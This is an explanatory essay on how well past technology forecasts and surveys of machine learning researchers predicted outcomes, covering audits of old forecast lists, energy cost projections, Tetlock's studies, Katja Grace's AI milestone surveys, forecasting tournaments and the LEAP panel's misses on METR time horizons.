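Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was predicting that software would read images better, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts this as false because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown, which is a separate question. Software has matched or beaten radiologists on some well-defined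 image tasks, but by 2021 it had not done so across all their work. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and had spoken too broadly. He was a leading expert on neural networks, but his advice to hospitals also depended on what radiologists do all day, how regulators behave and how many scans doctors order, which were outside his expertise.

### Auditing whole lists of forecasts

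A better way to measure accuracy is to score every prediction on a list written before the outcomes were known. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The list names 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight judges with experience in industry and universities grade each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

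About 45 of the 100 predictions passed. The judges gave top marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

How bad is 45%? That depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the list, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, settles the matter fairly well with a second list from the same book. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds anywhere from one to five against up to five to one in favour. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so the "very likely" items should all have been above that. If we take 90% for each, their Brier score is

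$$0.45 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.45.$$

Someone who had said 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

Accuracy also varied by field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady trends in the cost and power of electronics were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. Commenting on the book, the economist John Kay says that someone in 1966 who expected the historical pace of change to continue would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

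The largest audits began with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts with outcomes and recorded nine attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and time horizon. This first round covered 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A 2012 extension checked 1,055 fairly specific forecasts out of 2,279 that its analysts had found in 300 documents.

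A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts for up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Of the nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts that used numerical data did best on timing, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at any date. Fye and colleagues therefore concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Simon's chess forecast fits this pattern. Experts may also have had a higher hit rate because they chose safer events to predict, which the audit could not rule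 out.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins applied the same rule to forecasts for ten or more years ahead, including forecasts of population, energy and the economy. Muehlhauser's organisation, which funds research and charities, had commissioned the study and chosen the documents the forecasts came from. Mullins's team could check 435 of the 761 usable forecasts.

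| Forecasting method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The table is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The low figure for experts could reflect unusually poor forecasts by RAND's panels that year, or unusually hard questions. Some of the questions were also odd. One forecast had soldiers carrying a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins also rescored part of *The Year 2000* and counted 12 successes in 32, or 38%, which is close to Albright's result despite the different scoring rule.

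The most favourable audit came from two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement they felt competent to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about guns, armour and vehicles 0.65. Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the figure for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* and concluded that long-term forecasting can be quite accurate.

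The scoring rule probably explains much of why these forecasts did so much better than the 14% that Fye's team found at long range. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as successful if a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, so a drone forecast from 1996 passed even if armies had the drone by 2005. Under the 30% rule, the same forecast would have missed, because the drone had to arrive between roughly 2013 and 2027. The Army scientists also gave partial credit, and Kott and Perconti treated statements such as "it is possible, if research goes well" as plain predictions that the technology would exist. It is hard to say how much of the 0.76 reflects skill, because nobody asked ordinary officers in 1996 what they expected.

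### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

That missing comparison is one of the main reasons Muehlhauser learned so little from old long-range forecasts. Most of the difficulty comes from vague wording and unstated confidence, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Mullins's team encountered forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for dates when those countries no longer existed.

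Fye's and Mullins's teams compared forecasting methods with random guesses and found that most methods did better, but Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing. A random guess is much harder to define for the date of the first lunar base than for a yes-or-no question. He adds that forecasters who didn't expect anyone to check their predictions had little reason to try hard.

### Energy experts against trend lines

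Energy costs avoid several of these problems because prices are recorded every year. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took estimates of future costs that researchers had collected from experts for six energy technologies and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. They did the same for forecasts that simple models would have produced from the data available at the time.

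One kind of model uses Wright's law, which links cost to experience:

$$c(x) = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $x$ is the total amount produced so far, and $c_0$ is the cost when the total was $x_0$. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. For solar panels that factor has been roughly 0.8, so ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%. The other kind uses a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and neither model includes any information about how solar panels work.

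The 2019 costs fell within the models' ranges more often than within the experts' ranges, and the models' middle estimates were closer. The experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030, so they still seem overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, describe the same pattern in earlier reviews, where actual values too often fell outside the experts' ranges. Experts still have an advantage with new technologies, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* mentions, because models have no past trend to extend and expert opinion may be all that is available.

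Costs fell faster than nearly all the forecasts, by experts and models alike, had predicted, probably because governments and markets changed the whole energy industry. Larger computer models of the energy system did even worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that they persistently overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how much of it people would install. Its research team collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall reduces the cost by less than a quarter, while a 15% annual fall reduces it by four fifths.

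This comparison of forecasts with observed 2019 costs is the best evidence that specialists can be too pessimistic as a group, but its sample is biased toward that result. It includes only technologies that somebody had managed to get working and sell. Fusion power is therefore missing, so the comparison leaves out the physicists who expected it by 2019.

### Does knowing the subject help?

None of these audits quite tests scientists on their own fields. Kahn was a physicist turned military strategist, and one of the five authors Kott and Perconti assessed was writing a thriller. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts is further from the subject but much better designed. He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise,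 fall or stay about the same, so he knew what a random guesser would score.

Tetlock asked each expert about countries inside and outside their speciality. Specialists did little better than experts from other areas, and simply extrapolating recent trends beat both. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Their long-range forecasts inside their own speciality were especially poor, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material to defend the idea.

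Muehlhauser notes that Tetlock's 2005 book mostly reported forecasts for one to five years ahead, and that accuracy fell less over that range than he had assumed. He says the book could therefore hardly show that forecasts are worthless beyond five years, though people often cite it as proof of this. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders, so expertise sometimes helps a good deal even over decades. A specialist can look for the reactors, enrichment plants and trained staff that a nuclear programme needs, whereas a border can change because a government collapses.

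This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition requires reliable cues and practice with feedback. When cues are weak, simple models do well because they use them the same way every time, while people are easily swayed by the latest result. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure after learning the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between them, and so gave them the disease he predicted. A researcher whose pessimism cuts off funding for an idea gets the same kind of self-fulfilling feedback.

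### What the counts can and cannot tell us

In these audits, between about 15% and 75% of forecasts that named a technology and a date ten or more years away came true, depending on how strict the scoring was. The forecasters whose confidence we can judge were overconfident, Kahn and Wiener by a wide margin.

The direction of the error is less clear. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. But an error in timing can be measured only if the event has happened. Human hibernation has not happened, so the calculation leaves it out, although predicting it was more overoptimistic than predicting any event ten years too early. Once we include the events that never happened, technology forecasts as a whole look too optimistic. Forecasts of energy costs are the clear exception, and forecasts about electronics have been another.

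These audits contain hardly any predictions of limits. Forecasters list things that will happen, and only five of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements are negative, all from the same author. He correctly predicted that armies would have no electromagnetic guns by 2020, but wrongly predicted that their networks would be unable to carry images on the battlefield. The other three concerned laser weapons, battery-driven vehicles and lighter tanks. Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 study of mental health care in which experts expected nine developments and ruled out nine others. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, though this is a tiny sample.

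Optimists' lists of predictions give a rough idea of how often denials are right. Kahn and Wiener, both professional futurists, picked 100 innovations as very likely by 2000, and someone who had answered "not by 2000" to all of them would have been right about 55 times. Denying all of Kott and Perconti's statements would have been right for only one in five. Goals that scientists call impossible are presumably harder on average than the ones on these lists, so a denial that gives a date should be right more often than not. But scientists tend to make such denials in public when somebody credible has just claimed the opposite, as Szilard did, and the odds in those cases could be much closer to even.

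Predictions that something will never work are harder to score than predictions with a date. Because they have no deadline, they can be proved wrong at any time but never confirmed, so the number of errors in a given set can only stay the same or rise. A fair count would take every claim of infeasibility in, say, all the papers from one conference in 1980 and score each one in 2000 and again in 2020. None of the audits that Muehlhauser or Kott and Perconti discuss did this, so there is still no measured failure rate for scientists' predictions about the limits of their own fields.

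## What surveys of machine learning researchers predicted

Machine learning researchers have recorded their expectations more fully than the scientists in the earlier cases. Since 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has asked thousands of them when AI will be able to do each task on a fixed list. Their answers are dates and probabilities, which anyone can score later. Some answers amount to predictions of a limit. In 2016, for example, the typical respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051.

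### The panels and their questions

Before Grace, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than fifty years, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Grace writes to people who have recently published at leading machine learning conferences instead of picking the experts herself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A fourth round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

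| Round | Conferences and journals | People who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% |

These response rates are ordinary for surveys of this size. They would skew the results if the people who ignored the invitation held different views, so Grace's team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and, in 2023, paid each respondent $50. Heavily cited researchers and people in industry still replied less often than others. In 2023, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the dates people gave for human-level AI, which suggests that the shortage of senior researchers did little to skew the results and that experience did not improve anyone's predictions. The shortage of people from industry is more worrying. Grace's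 team thinks the latest round has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team uses to find researchers.

The 2016 survey listed 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing a school history essay, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds and proving new theorems. Grace's team kept them all in later rounds and added seven in 2023. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore do not have to guess what companies will want to build, but their predictions are harder to score because outsiders can see only what a laboratory has done.

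### How the 2016 panel scored

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 milestones six and a half years after the survey. He allowed laboratories a year to build what had become feasible, so he used the panel's probabilities for five and a half years ahead. He judged that AI had publicly reached ten milestones, but thought the number could be anywhere from seven to fifteen. The panel's probabilities added up to about nine milestones.

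The panel's Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. To test whether a more cautious or more hopeful panel would have done better, Levermore multiplied every waiting time by 1.5, then divided every one by 1.5. Both changes worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Shifting by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for earlier ones. The panel had therefore judged the overall pace about right. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the panel also had some idea of which milestones would come first.

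It was not a very good idea, however. Someone who knew only that AI would reach ten of the 32, and who gave each milestone the same 31%, would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} \approx 0.21.$$

Everything the researchers knew about particular tasks improved on this by about 0.02. (Levermore's method may have cost them a little. If the panel gave a milestone 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he counted the forecast for the years between as 10%.)

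In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander lists the panel's median date for each milestone next to what had happened by 2023. He graded a little more generously than Levermore and found that AI had reached 11 milestones. In the table below, which is based on his list, a milestone is "likely" if its median date was 2023 or earlier.

| Panel's view in 2016 | AI reached it by 2023 | AI had not reached it | Total |
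|---|---|---|---|
| Likely by 2023 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Unlikely by 2023 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Total | 11 | 21 | 32 |

When the panel thought a milestone unlikely, it was right 15 times out of 21, or 71%. AI missed 66% of all the milestones, so a listener who heard "unlikely" learned very little. The panel called 71% of the milestones that AI missed unlikely, and 55% of those it reached, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3. A listener who began at even odds should have become about 57% confident that AI would miss the milestone. The sample is small enough for two gradings to matter. Later in the same article, Alexander marks two of the surprises, speech transcription and reconstructing a scene from video, as not yet reached. That raises the ratio to 1.7, which is still weak evidence.

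### The 2022 panel and the milestones already behind it

Grace asked a new panel about the same 32 milestones in the summer of 2022, and its predictions looked much worse. Alexander found nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all before the panel's median date. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the panel answered. A poker program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, yet the panel did not expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. By 2021 AI could also sort unfamiliar images into categories and write simple sorting programs, both of which the panel expected in 2025. Respondents may have suspected a trick, or assumed that a question about the future must mean something harder than what existed. But as Alexander points out,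 that can't explain the panel's dates for five other milestones, which AI had not yet reached when the panel answered. The panel put them four to ten years away, and Alexander's judges credited them to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed.

Nine predictions were too late and none were too early, but this count exaggerates the panel's bias. The earliest median date the panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so in 2023 none could yet have been overdue, and only predictions that were too late could be identified. The eight milestones reached very early are better evidence of bias. The panel gave 32 milestones less than a 10% chance each of having been reached. If it were calibrated, about three of them at most should have been reached, but eight were.

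Part of the reason is probably that respondents knew little about neighbouring subjects. The surveys gave each respondent a few milestones at random, whatever their speciality, so someone who trains robot arms could be asked about poker programs, which they have no particular reason to follow. Kahneman and Klein's point about uneven expertise applies here, since respondents were experts in machine learning but seldom in the task they were asked about.

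### The same forecasts in December 2026

In 2023, a forecast of 2051 counted in the panel's favour simply because 2051 was a long way off. The largest errors were hiding among those distant dates. The 2016 panel placed only four milestones after 2026:

- translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document (2036)
- writing a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list (2046)
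- matching the best entrants in the Putnam (2051)
- proving theorems worthy of leading journals (2066).

AI has already reached both mathematical milestones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard in the main contest for school pupils. Later that year a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. By late 2026 AI was also proving new theorems that leading journals would want. The panel's median dates were about 25 years too late for the Putnam and 40 years too late for the theorems. (The full wording of the theorem milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself and to do so routinely, which is harder to check.)

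These two misses would damage the panel's score. If the panel gave each of the two milestones a 10% chance, the score for each would rise from 0.01 to 0.81, adding 1.6 to the total and 0.05 to the average over 32 milestones. If nothing else changed, the average would rise from 0.19 to 0.24, hardly better than saying 50% every time.

Later panels predicted earlier dates for the mathematics tasks, but these were still too late. The 2022 panel's median prediction was 2027 for the Putnam, about two years late, and 2037 for publishable theorems. The 2023 panel gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. The six exceptions were proving publishable theorems, solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, wiring a house, and working out the equations that govern a virtual world. AI did the first two within about three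 years. Grace and colleagues note that the same panel expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it did either of them.

The researchers may have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. Few people can prove a publishable theorem, while almost anyone can fold a shirt. But a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can train on huge numbers of problems and get feedback on whether it succeeded. A robot has to train on actual shirts, or on simulations that model cloth poorly.

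The physical tasks, except running, came more slowly than the panel expected. The 2016 median forecast for a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres was 2026. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any human runner, so the panel was almost exactly right. The panel expected robots to fold laundry as fast as an ordinary clothing-shop employee by 2022, but the robots that companies showed folding clothes in 2025 were still slower. The Lego milestone is also demanding, because it requires a general-purpose robot to build any set from its instructions.

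The panel's overall pace still looks reasonable. It gave 28 milestones at least an even chance of happening by 2026, so about 14 or more should have happened. Alexander graded 11 as achieved, and the running robot makes 12. Current systems also read text aloud and translate common languages well enough that a fair judge would probably pass both, which brings the count to 14 without the more doubtful cases. The panel's ranking of the tasks looks worse than it did in 2023, and the worst errors were in the tasks it thought furthest away. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' more recent forecasts, for the 18 months to October 2026, were also too slow.

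### How the wording changes the answer

The most quoted results concern human-level AI, which Grace's team describes in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it decades later in every survey.

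| Round | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This looks like a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers even though its content stays the same. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. Before respondents estimate a date for all occupations, they consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may lead them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that could hardly account for a difference of 69 years.

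Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while Grace's team uses it for a machine that beats people at every task. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap but mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition to it. That definition would justify much of the gap, because doing most jobs adequately is easier than doing all of them better than people do.

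Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Half were given a probability and asked for a year ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half were given a year and asked for a probability ("how likely is it within ten years?"). A person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. In 2016, those asked for a year put a 50% chance on a Top 40 song by AI within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave it 27.5%. In 2023, a 50% chance of machines that can do all tasks was 17 years away for those asked for a year and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities.

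This affects how to read the 2016 panel's good score of 0.19, because Levermore scored only the people who supplied years. He could not score the other half, who had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, because the first of those dates did not arrive until 2026. That half was more pessimistic on most questions, and Levermore's own test showed that dates 1.5 times further away would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. The 0.19 therefore applies to only one wording of the questions, and the same researchers might have scored no better than a coin toss if Grace had asked them for probabilities instead.

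The single date in the headlines is calculated from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices, which can affect the result. In an extreme case, if half of a panel is certain that something will happen in ten years and the other half is certain that it will take a hundred, the average curve stays at 50% for ninety years. One person changing sides could then move the reported date by that much.

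### What kind of judgment the answers record

When small changes in wording have large effects on answers, people are usually making up their minds as they answer. The details of the survey support this. Grace's team estimated that the 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and it covered the risks and social effects of AI as well as the milestones. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace defends how her team chose and questioned people, but sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

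The survey answers show what a broad and fairly well-informed group assumes when asked, which is useful for checking a newspaper's claim that "most AI researchers" believe something. The thousands of respondents did not each work out how a robot might fold a shirt. Averaging their answers can cancel individual errors but not those that everybody shares, such as the belief that research mathematics must be automated late.

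People may also have different events in mind. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that it already exists, 52.4% that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9% that it is impossible. The poll is small and is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But if researchers disagree about whether such a system already exists, they probably disagree about more than the speed of progress.

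### Dates that move with the calendar

Alexander noticed that many of the predicted dates moved later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between zero, if the researchers had kept to their earlier dates, and six, if they had predicted the same number of years from the present as before.

Alexander connects this with Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of human-level AI are always about 30 years away. Müller and Bostrom mention a similar cluster at around 25 years. Alexander's explanation is that people use the number of years as a signal. Thirty years is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Similarly, "about six years" might mean "hard, but people are getting somewhere", whether the respondent said it in 2016 or 2022. If AI first managed the task in 2023, respondents who gave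 that answer in 2016 would look prescient, while those who gave it in 2022 would look foolish.

The listed medians suggest that respondents favored round numbers. In the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In the 2022 survey, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten.

Platt's law explains less of the drift than it seems to, though. By the summer of 2022, AI had missed the predicted dates for seven milestones, including laundry and Angry Birds, so any forecaster would have had to choose new dates. Without those seven, the median shift falls from three years to one. Even with rounded answers, researchers cut their estimates for eight milestones from ten years away in 2016 to five in 2022, which moved the predicted dates only from 2026 to 2027.

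The law also doesn't fit the surveys' best-known forecast. In 2016, the researchers surveyed put an even chance of machines that can do every task 45 years away. They put it 38 years away in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The predicted date hardly moved for the first six years, as it should if nothing surprising happens. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five by the end of 2024. Forecasters who have taken in all the available evidence should be unable to guess which way their next revision will go. Two large revisions in the same direction are too few to prove much, but we would expect them from people who were slow to absorb the news.

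## Researchers compared with professional forecasters, company leaders and trend lines

The conference surveys covered only machine learning researchers, so they cannot show whether anyone else would have predicted better. Superforecasters are an obvious comparison, because they have excellent forecasting records but usually no training in AI. A trend line is another, because drawing one requires no knowledge of the field.

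### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts about threats to humanity, tried to change each other's minds, and had incentives to be accurate. The outcomes of 38 questions were clear by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public.

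The specialists did better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that later occurred. Three were language models' scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

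| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The test is harsh because it includes only things that happened, so a person who expected every kind of AI progress would have scored best. All four also came about because language models improved faster than either group expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Still, the specialists gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

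The AI specialists may have known more than the superforecasters, or they may just have been more hopeful about their own subject. The climate results suggest the second explanation. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts on solar costs, however, have usually expected too little progress. Two fields are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would explain why the groups tied overall.

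In both groups, individual forecasters scored no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

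Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. A better test will come in 2030, when more questions close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### The LEAP panel and METR's time horizon

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, known as LEAP, that the institute started in June 2025. The survey's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as Grace's respondents.

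Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the computer scientists' forecasts and the economists', and few were statistically significant. If understanding how language models work helped people predict what the models will do, the two groups' forecasts should differ more. People within each profession disagreed a great deal, however. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's stated uncertainty. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and expected slightly less progress where they did not.

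Several of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That set had only 15 problems, so the miss amounts to a few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the leading earlier models had solved three between them.

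The panel's best-documented miss concerns the 80% time horizon, a measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that it completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

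These forecasts look like an extrapolation of the wrong trend. METR's early measurements had the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019, but about every four months from 2024. The rest of the year was 8.4 months long, so the two rates give

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours} \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5 \times 2^{8.4/4} \approx 6.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Extrapolating at the slower rate gives almost exactly the experts' median, though they may not have made that calculation. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was on the panel, predicted 6 hours. He says he hedged earlier forecasts, often by putting them halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Anyone who extrapolates has to choose which period of data to use, and here that choice changed the result by a factor of nearly two.

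Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the model that reached it, which accounts for part of the surprise, may already have existed when the panelists answered. Similarly, poker programs had already beaten professionals when Grace's 2022 panel predicted that they would.

Someone could forecast the time horizon correctly and still misjudge how much useful work AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that real projects are messier than METR's tasks and that AI handles much shorter stretches of them. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. A forecaster who expected slow progress could therefore have badly underestimated METR's time horizons but been much less wrong about AI's work on real projects.

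### A vote share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most quoted results was misinterpreted in the first version of its report, in November 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then pick each one as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. This was reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, and contrasted with the views of the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029.

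Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An invented panelist shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid", and 10% likely that four fifths will. Her expected share is

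$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 26\%,$$

but she sees only a 10% chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

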